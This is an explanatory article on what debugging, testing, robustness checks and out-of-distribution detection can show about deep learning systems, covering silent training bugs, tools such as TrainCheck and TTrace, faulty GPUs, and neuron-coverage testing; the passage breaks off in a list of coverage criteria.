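# Trustworthiness of deep learning systems: what debugging, testing, robustness and out-of-distribution detection can show

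## What it means for a deep learning system to be trustworthy

A deep learning system is software built around a neural network, a calculation that depends on many numbers a computer has set by working through examples. Developers use such systems for tasks whose rules nobody can write down in full, such as recognising a pedestrian in a photograph. A system is trustworthy when relying on it for a stated use is justified. The usual justification is accuracy, the share of right answers the system gives on examples held back from training. But a system with high accuracy can still be unfit for its job, and since about 2016 researchers in machine learning and software engineering have looked for evidence besides accuracy.

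Technical work on debugging, testing, robustness and unfamiliar inputs mostly concerns whether a system gives correct answers in the settings where people intend to use it. Standards for trustworthy AI also cover fairness, privacy and accountability, as Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) explain in *Machine Learning Robustness*.

### How a network is trained and tested

A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds the results and a number called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example with two inputs, 0 and 1, and biases of zero. A neuron with weights 4 and 1 computes 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 and outputs 1. A neighbouring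 neuron with weights 0 and −2 computes −2 and outputs 0. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. Its last layer has one neuron for each possible label, and it chooses the label whose neuron has the largest value.

A training program, rather than the developer, sets the network's weights. The developer collects examples with their right answers (the labels), chooses an arrangement of layers and writes the training program, usually on top of a framework such as TensorFlow. The program repeatedly runs the examples through the network, computes a number called the loss that grows as the network's answers get further from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Secure Deep Learning Engineering* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) points out that most developers can watch only the loss and the accuracy during training, so they have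 great trouble finding out why when it goes badly.

Suppose a developer builds a classifier that sorts photographs from a city's roadside cameras into ten classes, including cars, buses, motorcycles and pedestrians. The developer has 60,000 labelled photographs, all taken in daytime, and trains the network on 50,000 of them, keeping the other 10,000 for testing. The network classifies 9,800 of the test photographs correctly, an accuracy of 98%. Because it had no chance to memorise them, this accuracy is some evidence of how well it will classify new photographs.

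If the test images are random draws from a source of daytime photographs, 98% accuracy on 10,000 of them estimates the chance of a right answer on the next photograph from that source. The standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 10,000), or 0.0014, so the true figure is somewhere around 97.7% to 98.3%. The estimate doesn't apply to a photograph taken at midnight, because that isn't a draw from the same source. Testing on ten times as many daytime photographs would only narrow the range for daytime accuracy.

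### Trust, faults and failures

Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on a system, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a person trusts a model when they believe it can keep some commitment and they accept being vulnerable to what it does, which requires them to perceive some risk. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) adopts a definition of trustworthiness as the capability to fulfil explicit commitments fixed in advance. Trustworthiness depends on what people want the system for, so the roadside classifier might, with the same weights, be trustworthy for counting traffic and untrustworthy for triggering a car's brakes.

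People can trust a system that isn't trustworthy, or distrust one that is. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* counts trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and tests this by asking whether a person's trust would change if the system became better or worse at its task. A city engineer who trusts the classifier because its display looks professional fails this test. Less obviously, an engineer who trusts it at night because it scored 98% on daytime photographs also fails, since that score would be the same however badly the network did after dark.

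Engineers of ordinary computer systems had a similar idea much earlier. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defined dependability as the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. It also distinguished a failure, in which a system's service departs from correct service, from a fault, which is the cause of a failure. A fault may stay dormant for a long time before it causes a failure.

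A failure of a network is a wrong output on a particular input, such as the label "car" for a photograph of a bus. A fault is a defect in the training program, the data or the trained network that can cause wrong behaviour. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 methods for repairing networks, all of which treat the wrong predictions themselves as the faults. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) uses "bug" for any imperfection in the data, the learning program or the framework that makes existing conditions differ from required ones.

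It is harder to specify what is required of a deep learning system than of ordinary software. Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*, give the example of a pedestrian detector, whose full specification would have to cover every distance, pose and degree of concealment behind other objects. In practice, the labels are used in place of a full specification. The test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right, and for the 10,000 test photographs it is a label that a person attached, perhaps carelessly. If the people who labelled the photographs regularly marked vans as cars, a network that makes the same mistake scores well.

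### Correctness and robustness

Zhang and colleagues define correctness as a probability. Let h(x) be the network's answer on an input x, let c(x) be the true answer, and let D be the distribution of the data the system will meet in future. Correctness is then

E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], with x drawn from D.

D is the operating distribution, which describes the inputs that occur in use and how often they occur. The training distribution is the one the training examples come from. Accuracy on m test examples, the number of right answers divided by m, estimates E(h) only if those examples come from D. Strictly speaking, they seldom do, because future data do not exist yet and developers use held-back data to simulate them.

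The estimate can be wrong even when every photograph is of a familiar kind, because some kinds may be more common in use than in the test set. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 test photographs show motorcycles, and the network gets 100 of those wrong and 100 of the other 9,800 wrong. It is then right on 98% of the test set. On a street where motorcycles are 30% of the traffic, it would be right on only 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.99, or about 84%.

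Robustness is the same kind of probability, but for altered inputs. As You and colleagues define it, robustness is the chance that the network still answers correctly on x + Δ, where Δ is a change no larger than ε. For a photograph, ε might limit each pixel's change to 3% of its range. The formula doesn't specify how Δ is chosen. If Δ is random, robustness is an average over random disturbances. If an opponent chooses Δ, an input counts as a success only when no permitted change produces a wrong answer, and the result can be drastically lower. DeepMind's *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* reports that many networks that looked robust against weak attacks got essentially nothing right against stronger ones. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong.

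Changes caused by fog or a dirty lens do not stay within a fixed limit for each pixel, so Ben Braiek and Khomh define robustness more generally, as performance that does not fall below a permitted tolerance under a stated domain of changes. Both the tolerance and the domain need to be stated. The acceptable drop in performance is much smaller for a clinical decision tool than for a spam filter. One simple measure they describe divides accuracy under the change by accuracy without it, so a fall from 98% to 83% in fog gives 0.85.

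Devanbu and colleagues observe that a network cannot be robust to small changes in every image unless it gives all images the same label, because one could walk from any image to any other in small steps without the label ever changing. Claims of robustness therefore concern the neighbourhoods of chosen inputs, and some do not require the output to be correct. The definition of local robustness in Zhang and colleagues requires only that the output stay the same near a given input, so a network that labels a bus as a car under every small change meets it.

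### When use differs from training

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves their correct labels the same, as when fog changes how a bus looks. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it formally as a difference between training and use in the distribution of the inputs, P(X), while the distribution of labels given an input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Semantic shift occurs when the network receives inputs whose correct label is not among those it can give. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses familiar objects at night as an example of covariate shift, and a bicycle that belongs to no class in the training data as an example of semantic shift.

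The system should respond differently in the two cases. The bus at night has a right answer, and we can check whether the network gives it. If the roadside classifier has no class for bicycles, every answer it can give for one is wrong, so it should give none and pass the photograph to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a matching split in research. Researchers use covariate shift mostly to measure how well performance holds up, while work on detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those that do not come from the training distribution, concentrates on new classes.

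The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. Yang and colleagues count adversarial examples as covariate shift, which puts a deliberate attack in the same category as bad weather. The street full of motorcycles doesn't fit either category well. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats such a change in class proportions as label shift and sets it aside because it doesn't change what kinds of input can occur. The formal definitions also compare whole distributions, whereas a camera system has to process one photograph at a time.

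### One score, three places for trouble

The roadside classifier could still score 98% if the training program or the trained network had a problem, or if the training data didn't match the data it receives in use.

The routine that loads the photographs could swap the red and blue colour channels. If the same routine prepares the test images, the network is trained and tested on swapped colours and still scores 98%. The software inside the cameras keeps the colours in the normal order, so on the street the network receives images unlike any it trained on, and accuracy drops. This is a silent error because nothing crashes and the loss falls as it should.

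Even if the training program is correct, the trained network may still get half the motorcycles wrong, or change its answer when someone adds a little calculated noise to the input. DeepMind mentions an image classifier that was better than people at its task, but could label a sloth as a race car when such noise was added. In these cases, the training program did what its author intended, but the weights it produced give wrong answers for some inputs.

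A third possibility is that the program has no defect and the network does well on daytime photographs of all ten classes, but the photographs then change because winter comes or the city opens a bicycle lane.

Correcting the loading routine and collecting photographs of bicycles solve different problems, and neither helps with the other. You et al. draw one of these distinctions explicitly by excluding tools that modify training code from their comparison and keeping those that repair the trained model.

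### Four questions

Debugging checks whether the network was built as intended. The developer examines the training program and the signals it produces as it runs. In the example, the developer would compare the loading routine's output with the photographs on disk, and would need no new photographs.

To find where a trained network fails, researchers generate new inputs for it, for instance by darkening photographs or painting rain onto them. They need an oracle for each new input, which is a way to tell whether the network's answer is correct. They often choose changes that should leave the right answer the same, so different answers to the original and changed inputs reveal a failure even without a label.

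*How much change can the system tolerate?* The researcher chooses a set of changes to the input, then either measures accuracy under them or proves that none of them alters the answer. Such a proof is called a certificate. It takes the weights as given, so the colour swap could go undetected even if the certificate is valid.

An OOD detector checks, during use and without labels, whether each photograph resembles the network's training data. It does not fix the network's defects, but it gives the surrounding system a chance to avoid acting on a bad answer. In the older scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, this is fault tolerance, while debugging and testing belong to fault removal.

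### How the questions became one agenda

*Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) describes how machine learning researchers and software engineers used the word "testing" differently. Machine learning researchers meant estimating a model's prediction accuracy on a dataset, while software engineers meant evaluating a whole system against a range of requirements, including how its components work together.

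The parts of a common research agenda appeared at about the same time. In 2017 the term "out-of-distribution detection" came into use, Pei and colleagues proposed the first measure of how much of a network a set of tests exercises, and Katz and colleagues published a method for proving properties of small networks. Zhang and colleagues looked for papers on testing machine learning published from 2007 to mid-2019, and 85% of those they found had appeared since 2016.

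Surveys then began to bring this work together. In October 2018 Ma and colleagues, whose backgrounds were in AI, software engineering and security, sorted 223 papers and found 86 on security and privacy, 65 on interpretability and 53 on testing and verification. They asked software engineers for new tools to debug the training process, which they regarded as close to a black box. Huang and colleagues covered 202 papers on verification, testing, adversarial attack and defence, and interpretability. They used the formula "Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation", based on practice in the car and aircraft industries, and listed detecting OOD inputs and monitoring networks in use among the future challenges. Machine learning researchers at DeepMind, in turn, adopted the programmer's definition of a bug, behaviour inconsistent with a specification, and applied it to trained networks.

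Of the 144 papers that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, around 120 dealt with supervised learning, in which a system trains on labelled examples. Only one tested reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Most of what researchers knew by 2019 was therefore about systems much like the roadside classifier.

In late 2019 the US National Science Foundation sponsored a workshop in San Diego alongside a leading conference on automated software engineering. The workshop report by Devanbu and colleagues set out a joint programme for deciding what to test in a deep learning system, generating the inputs, measuring progress and debugging what the tests uncover. *Cats are not fish* (Berend, Xie and colleagues, 2020) brought OOD detection into this testing work by taking account of the training distribution when both testing and retraining networks. Networks retrained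 this way did up to 21.5% better than those retrained without regard to the distribution.

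## The case for debugging the program that trains the network

The roadside classifier's swapped colour channels are an invented example of a silent error, but a real one occurred in 2022 during the training of BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion weights. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, training took three and a half months on 384 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in deep learning.

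A network of that size does not fit on one GPU, so the training program divided most layers among several. But each GPU kept a full copy of some small layers called LayerNorm, which rescale the numbers passing between the larger ones, and these copies had to stay identical. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the weights. The optimizer was supposed to apply gradient clipping, which shrinks adjustments that are too large, on every GPU. For the LayerNorm layers it did so only on the first GPU, so the copies received different adjustments and drifted apart.

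Nothing crashed, and the loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers noticed the drift after ten days, while investigating another error. They needed at least nine more days to merge the copies and limit the damage. Hugging Face's own account describes the training as "surprisingly smooth" and the optimizer as last-minute work.

The loss curve came from a network with several versions of its LayerNorm weights, but a finished model has only one, so the BLOOM developers could have released a different network from the one whose loss they had been watching. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model to measure the effect. Merging the copies changed the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 iterations (rounds of computing the loss and adjusting the weights) and by 4.7% after 4,000.

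This is the main reason to debug the training program before relying on other evidence. A test score measures the network the program produced, but doesn't show how good the network would have been without the fault. The test may also use the same faulty code, as with the swapped colours. If the developer fixes the network's wrong answers without fixing the program, the fault will still be there the next time they train.

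A fault in the program is sometimes harmless because the network still does its job. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for checking models before training, describes a bug in which the program converts the network's outputs to probabilities twice, and the only effect is slower training. But developers can't judge whether a fault is harmless until they know about it. A more serious limitation is that debugging the program doesn't fill gaps in the data, such as the missing bicycles.

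### Why the faults stay hidden

Training lowers the loss of whatever calculation the program actually performs, so it can partly compensate for a mistake in that calculation. The resulting network often works, but less well than it should.

The loss also fluctuates from one iteration to the next, which hides small errors. In *SDCs in the Wild*, a study of faulty GPUs at ByteDance, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately altered 10% of the values in a training run by 1% or by 10%. At first the loss differed from an unaltered run's by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on.

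Even a visible anomaly in the loss is hard to interpret, because nobody knows in advance what loss a correct program would reach. The loss of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, had not fallen for seven days when a developer noticed. There is also no general test for wrong results inside the libraries that training programs use. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out that the correct result depends on the function, its inputs and the context of the call.

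Jiang, Zhou and colleagues collected 88 silent errors with known causes from bug reports, forums and industry accounts. Users' code caused 32% of them and the frameworks another 32%. Mathematical operations and hardware accounted for 12% each, and compilers for 8%. All of these errors were eventually found and explained, so the shares may be different among undiscovered ones.

Many bugs are outside the code that defines the network. *torchtest2* examined nine silent bugs from an existing collection and found that six were in the surrounding code. In one, the program shuffled the inputs and labels separately, so photographs would get other photographs' labels.

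### Tools that look for known mistakes

The older debugging tools search for kinds of mistake their designers already know about. Some check the program against fixed rules without running it. NeuraLint (2021) represents the program as a graph of its layers and settings, and looks for patterns that break a rule. A rule might require the last layer to have one neuron for each label, which would expose a ten-class roadside classifier with only nine outputs. This check wouldn't expose swapped colour channels, because the network's definition would still be correct.

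Other tools monitor the numbers that the program produces during training. *DeepLocalize* (2021) compared its checks with standard rules that stop training when the loss becomes an invalid number or when loss or accuracy stops improving. On one faulty program, the standard rules missed the problem. DeepLocalize detected it in about a thirtieth of the time they ran, but didn't locate the fault. On another, the rules for stalled loss and stalled accuracy both detected the problem, while DeepLocalize ran longer than either and missed it. UMLAUT (2021) combined checks on training behaviour with checks on the program's structure.

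A third approach is to train a classifier to recognise faults. DeepFD (2022) learns from labelled records of training runs, made by putting faults into working programs. Deep4Deep, the tool in *An Effective Data-Driven Approach for Localizing Deep Learning Faults* (2023), uses a neural network as the classifier and takes features of the program as well as its training signals. It did better than DeepLocalize and UMLAUT in its developers' own evaluation. Such classifiers can only name the types of fault in their training examples.

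The BLOOM fault would probably have escaped all of these. The network's definition was correct, the usual signals were normal, and nobody would have thought to list "LayerNorm copies drift apart on different GPUs" as a possible mistake beforehand.

### Inferring rules from runs that work

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that doesn't need such a list. It infers rules from programs known to work, usually the official examples for a framework such as PyTorch, and checks other training runs against them.

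TrainCheck first runs the example programs, wrapping the framework's functions to record the arguments and results of every call. It also logs changes to the weights and the optimizer. Saving all the weights each time would be too slow, so it saves a hash of them. A hash is a short code computed from the values, and it almost always changes if any value does. Each record includes context, such as the iteration and the GPU.

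The tool then uses templates to propose rules. One template is for rules that two variables always have equal values. Another is for rules that one event always happens during another, such as a change in the weights during the optimizer's update step. A third is for rules about the order of calls. For example, a PyTorch program should clear the gradients (the numbers that determine each weight's adjustment) left over from the last iteration before it computes new ones.

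Most proposed rules hold only sometimes. To catch the BLOOM fault, TrainCheck needs the rule that a weight has the same value on different GPUs, which is false for most layers because each GPU holds a different part of them. In the example run, the rule failed in 38 cases for every one where it held, so a method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it.

TrainCheck looks instead for a precondition, a set of conditions that is met in every case that satisfies the rule and in none that breaks it. In a simplified version of the BLOOM example, the satisfying case has three features:

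- the weight has a marker showing that it is not divided among GPUs;
- the two records come from different positions in the group of GPUs that share a layer;
- both records are of weights stored on a GPU.

The last feature is also present in all the cases that break the rule, so TrainCheck drops it. The remaining rule is that undivided weights must be equal across the group. When no single set of conditions works, TrainCheck splits the satisfying cases into subsets and looks for a precondition for each. If it still finds none, it discards the rule.

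During a new training run, TrainCheck records only what its chosen rules require. Whenever a rule's precondition is met, it checks the rule and reports any violation along with the relevant records. With 100 rules, this typically slowed training by less than 2%, though training very small networks took up to 1.6 times as long.

To test TrainCheck, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, 14 of which were not among the 88 they had studied. It caught 18, all within one iteration of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitor signals such as the loss for spikes, stalls and anomalies caught a combined total of two, and in both cases the network had completely stopped learning. Tools that check the dimensions of arrays caught one.

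TrainCheck inferred the rule for the BLOOM fault from a run on just two GPUs. In the reproduction, clipping first took effect in the second iteration and TrainCheck reported a violation in the third. The violations involved only undivided weights, which pointed to the optimizer's treatment of LayerNorm. TrainCheck's reports identified the exact cause of ten of the 18 detected errors and came close for the other eight.

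One of the two missed errors made a program miscount its training steps and stop early, and the other corrupted the saved copy of a network. TrainCheck doesn't track ordinary Python numbers or variables that exist only inside a function, so it had no record of either error.

The researchers also tried TrainCheck on open, unexplained bug reports, and it helped them find six previously unknown bugs. Users had already noticed that something was wrong in these cases, so this is better evidence that the tool helps with diagnosis than that it finds faults nobody suspects. In one case, a model stopped learning when its developer adapted the program to run on several GPUs. The software for doing this had replaced the model's weights with new ones, but the optimizer was still adjusting the old ones. TrainCheck reported that the update step changed none of the model's weights.

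TrainCheck produced 100 reports for that bug, and 48 were irrelevant. Some were triggered because the program never called a function that this kind of network doesn't use. The researchers say such reports are quick to dismiss. On programs without known bugs, the false-alarm rate was below 2% when TrainCheck inferred its rules from five or six similar programs.

The choice of example programs also limits what TrainCheck can find. One of the 18 errors affected mixture-of-experts networks, which send each input through a few of many sub-networks. Only one of the 15 available tutorials for the library trained such a network, so rules inferred from a random selection of tutorials would usually miss the error. And if every example program had the same fault, TrainCheck could infer a rule that treats it as normal.

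### Comparing a run with one that can be trusted

TrainCheck stores hashes, so it can check whether two sets of values are equal but not whether a single set is numerically right. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) checks the values themselves by comparing a program that uses many GPUs with a simpler version that runs on one. The single-GPU version is less likely to have mistakes because it doesn't have to divide the work or combine the results.

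The two programs start with the same weights and data and run for one iteration. TTrace collects the inputs and outputs of each part of the network, along with the gradients. A developer supplies notes on how the program divides its arrays. TTrace uses these notes to reassemble the pieces from different GPUs and match each array with its single-GPU counterpart.

Even if both programs are correct, the arrays will differ slightly because computers round numbers and the two programs add them in different orders. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Large models often use number formats with only two or three digits of precision, so these differences are not negligible.

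TTrace measures the difference between arrays A and B as

‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖,

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of A's entries. It then needs a tolerance, the largest difference that rounding could plausibly explain. Jiang, Fu and colleagues show that if each layer magnifies small changes by a factor close to 1, the expected rounding error in the output of L layers grows roughly in proportion to L × ε. Here ε is the relative rounding error of the number format. They prove that layers of a transformer, the design behind most language models, are likely to have this property at the start of training.

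TTrace estimates the tolerance by running the single-GPU program twice, the second time with random changes of about size ε in the inputs. The differences between the two runs show how much rounding error to expect in each array. The two bugs plotted in the paper caused errors of around 100ε, while rounding errors stayed close to ε.

A mistake in an early layer makes everything after it wrong too. TTrace can find the source by overwriting each part's inputs with the same values in both programs, so that only the faulty part gives a different output.

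TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs that the researchers reproduced from Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's widely used framework for training large models, and a companion NVIDIA library. It also found three new bugs, which NVIDIA confirmed. TTrace detected one of the known bugs in 54 seconds, while the loss curves of the two programs took 6 hours and 40 minutes to differ by 3%. But the method requires a version of the model small enough to run on one device, and it checks a particular model and configuration rather than the whole framework.

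Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpGuard* against allowing any tolerance when comparing runs, because a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a network's raw outputs but a sign of a serious bug when it appears in the loss. Their system, which is in use at ByteDance, requires two runs to match bit for bit. It makes this possible by fixing the random choices, the order of the data and the order in which GPUs add up their results. The first mismatch is then strong evidence of a fault.

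They developed it after cases such as a training run on about a thousand GPUs that triggered an alert after more than 3,000 steps. Experts spent five days investigating it without progress. The cause was a timing error in one low-level routine, which occasionally corrupted a few rows of an array. When the two runs first diverged, the loss differed by only about 0.00001, which a check that allowed small differences could easily have missed.

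When engineers can make both runs do the same arithmetic in the same order, checking for an exact match is more sensitive than allowing a tolerance. A single-GPU program and an ordinary multi-GPU program generally don't do the same arithmetic in the same order, so comparing them still requires either a tolerance or special software that imitates the single-GPU calculation.

### Compilers and inference software

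TrainCheck can't analyse code that a compiler has optimised. PyTorch's compiler translates a model into faster low-level instructions, and *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that it is a significant source of silent errors. Of 296 high-priority PyTorch bug reports from a single year, 57 (about 19%) concerned compiled models that gave wrong outputs without any warning. One such bug stopped the language model OLMo from training properly.

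Five existing tools for testing compilers together detected only 33.8% of the silent bugs in Li and colleagues' benchmark. They missed every bug in the stage where the compiler works out what calculation the Python program describes, because those bugs often involve operations that aren't calculations, which the tools never generate. Li and colleagues used a language model to modify existing tests to resemble the conditions behind known bugs. This exposed 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed.

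Silent errors can also appear after training, in the inference software that runs the finished network. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, collected 90 such errors from vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models. One error in vLLM lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a common benchmark by nearly 30%, although the model's weights were fine. Its answers still looked plausible, and developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found that vLLM was misusing a mechanism that limits how much of the preceding text the model uses. A good test score obtained with one program therefore doesn't guarantee the same performance in another.

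EKKA finds such errors by comparing the inference software with a slower, trusted implementation. The two often organise the same calculation differently, so language-model agents work out which components correspond and write code to line up their outputs. EKKA then computes, for each component, roughly

R = ‖X_T − Y‖ / ‖X_R − Y‖,

where X_T is the output of the software under suspicion, X_R is that of the trusted implementation, and Y is the trusted implementation's output at full precision. A value near 1 means that the suspect software is about as accurate as the number format allows. EKKA looks for the first component at which R rises and stays high. On a benchmark of real errors, its first diagnosis was correct 80% of the time.

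About 19% of the resolved errors that Gu and colleagues studied came purely from limited numerical precision. The code did what its programmers intended but still produced worse outputs, so checking it against their intentions wouldn't find these errors. Comparing it with a more precise calculation can find them.

### Faulty processors

A correct program can also produce wrong results if a processor computes something incorrectly. The BLOOM team lost one or two GPUs a week to hardware failures, but a crashed GPU can at least be noticed. In silent data corruption, a processor gives a wrong result and keeps running without reporting an error.

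Such corruption is rare per processor. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or about one every 1.9 million GPU-hours. BLOOM's training took about a million GPU-hours, so at that rate a run of its size would have a roughly even chance of avoiding corruption, and many current runs are much larger.

*TrainSDC* (2026) distinguishes errors that fade as training continues from those that bias later adjustments and leave the network permanently worse. An error that causes a large, immediate jump in the loss is not necessarily the more harmful kind.

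Zheng and colleagues examined 23 GPUs with confirmed defects. Only a quarter of the defects had shown up in tests before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared after around a year of use. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective devices at ByteDance. Some GPUs gave wrong results only in certain operations or for certain ranges of numbers, while their temperature readings and memory-error counts looked normal.

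In one incident, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state. The loss jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and jumped at different points in later runs. A software bug would usually cause a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware.

ByteDance now repeats the affected part of a run on two groups of GPUs, using the same data and the same order of operations. Healthy groups produce identical bits, so a mismatch narrows the search to a small group, and a more detailed comparison then identifies the faulty GPU. The company has dealt with 40 incidents this way. Once engineers isolate the faulty group, training can resume within an hour while they separately confirm which GPU is defective.

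## The case for generating tests systematically

A training program without bugs can still produce a network that misclassifies half the motorcycles, so developers have to test the network too. The usual test set is a random sample, which is good for estimating accuracy but bad for finding rare failures. Suppose the roadside classifier fails on white lorries against a bright sky, and one photograph in 10,000 shows such a lorry. A random test set of 10,000 photographs has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains one, the failure lowers the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

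Something similar happened on a real road in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot hit a trailer that its software failed to recognise against a bright sky. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) say in *DeepXplore* that Tesla's test set contained no such case. In *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, Pei, Wang and colleagues say that collecting more photographs at random is a poor remedy, because labelling them would take a lot of effort and many rare cases would still be missing. These researchers and other software engineers prefer to generate test inputs designed to exercise behaviour that earlier tests have not.

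### Judging an answer without a label

A generated photograph has no label, so the tester needs another oracle. Having people label every new input is slow, and some inputs are hard even for experts to label. A security specialist, for example, often can't tell whether a file is malicious without running it.

One solution is differential testing, which engineers had long used on compilers and PDF viewers. The tester gives the same input to several systems built for the same task. If two networks label a photograph "car" and a third labels it "bus", at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which network is wrong, so Pei and colleagues took the majority's answer as the probable label when they needed one.

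Differential testing can't find a mistake that all the networks make. Pei and colleagues thought this would seldom matter, since developers mostly build and train their networks independently. But the three networks they compared for each task had learned from the same dataset, and errors in its labels could make all three wrong in the same way. The method also has trouble with nearly identical networks. For two networks whose training sets of 60,000 images differed by a single image, the search found no disagreement in 1,000 steps. With a difference of 100 images, it found one after about 616 steps on average.

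Metamorphic testing needs only one network. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. Adding light fog to a photograph of a bus shouldn't change its label, and mirroring a photograph of a road should turn a left steering angle into an equal right one. The idea comes from ordinary software testing. For example, a tester can check a program that adds numbers without knowing any sums, because its answer for a and b should equal its answer for a and 0 plus its answer for b and 0.

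A car can follow a road safely at slightly different steering angles, so Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, allowed some tolerance. They accepted a network's angle θ for an altered image if

(θ* − θ)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where θ* is the human driver's angle for the original image, MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images, and λ is a number the tester chooses. They scaled the angles so that 1 means 25 degrees. With an MSE of 0.06 and λ = 5, the largest acceptable error is √0.3, or about 0.55, which is nearly 14 degrees. A larger λ gives fewer false alarms but misses more failures.

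Some changes also alter the correct answer. If a tester rotates a road image by 30 degrees, the original steering angle may be wrong. For simple changes such as rotation, Tian and colleagues therefore counted failures only at settings where the network's average error stayed close to its error on the original images. This removes many false alarms, but it would hide a change that makes the network steer worse on most images.

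### Neuron coverage

To decide which inputs to generate, testers need to know what their existing tests cover. In ordinary software, they often measure statement coverage, the share of the program's statements that the tests have run. Suppose a faulty line runs only when a 32-bit input has one particular value. A random test has about one chance in four billion of reaching it, but a coverage report shows that the line hasn't run. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) mentions a standard that requires tests to run every statement in the most critical software.

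Statement coverage provides almost no information about a network, because the program performs the same multiplications and additions for every input. Pei and colleagues ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks. The inputs ran all of the code in every network but activated at most about a third of the neurons, and no more than 1.5% in three networks that classify photographs.

The researchers proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is active on an input if its output exceeds a chosen threshold, and the neuron coverage of a test set T is

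NCov(T) = (neurons active on at least one input in T) / (all neurons).

The reasoning is that different neurons tend to respond to different features, such as wheels or noses, so a test that activates new neurons should exercise a learned feature that earlier tests missed. In a 268-neuron network that reads handwritten digits, two images of the same digit shared an average of 74 active neurons, compared with 46 for images of different digits.

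Consider a small network that receives two sensor readings, a and b, each between 0 and 1. It should raise an alarm if they differ by more than 0.2. Between the inputs and the output it has four hidden neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, a − b)
- h₂ = max(0, b − a)
- h₃ = max(0, a + b − 1)
- h₄ = max(0, 1 − a − b)

The difference between the readings is h₁ + h₂, so the output neuron should add these two and ignore the others. Suppose training has instead produced the score h₁ + h₂ − 0.5h₃, and the network raises an alarm when the score is above 0.2. With an activation threshold of zero, three tests and one further input give these results:

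| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Score | Alarm | Right? | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.35 | yes | yes | 50% |
| 0.3, 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 | yes | yes | 75% |
| 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.10 | no | yes | 100% |
| 1.0, 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.05 | no | **no** | 100% |

The first three tests reach full neuron coverage, and the network is right on all of them. In the fourth row the readings differ by 0.3, but there is no alarm. This input activates only h₁ and h₃, which the first test already activated, so a tester seeking full coverage would have no reason to try it.

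### Finer measures

The fourth input causes a failure because h₃ is large, but neuron coverage records only whether h₃ is above zero. Ma and colleagues proposed five criteria that use more of this information. For most of them, the tester first runs the training data through the network and notes each neuron's lowest and highest output.

To compute *k-multisection neuron coverage*, a tester divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and measures the share of all sections that the tests reach. In the sensor example, suppose every neuron's output ranged from 0 to 1 in training, and k is 5. The first three tests reach two sections for each neuron, or 8 of the 20 sections (40%). The failing input reaches a new section for h₁ and another for h₃, raising coverage to 50%, so a tester using this criterion would keep it.

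Tests with full coverage by this measure could still miss the failure, which requires a moderate h₁ and a large h₃ at the same time. A tester could reach every section of h₃ and h₄ using equal readings, and every section of h₁ and h₂ using pairs in which one reading is zero, but the network is right on all of these inputs.

The other four criteria are:

- *neuron boundary coverage*, which counts how many neurons the tests push above their training range and how many below it, as a share of all the possible cases (two per neuron);
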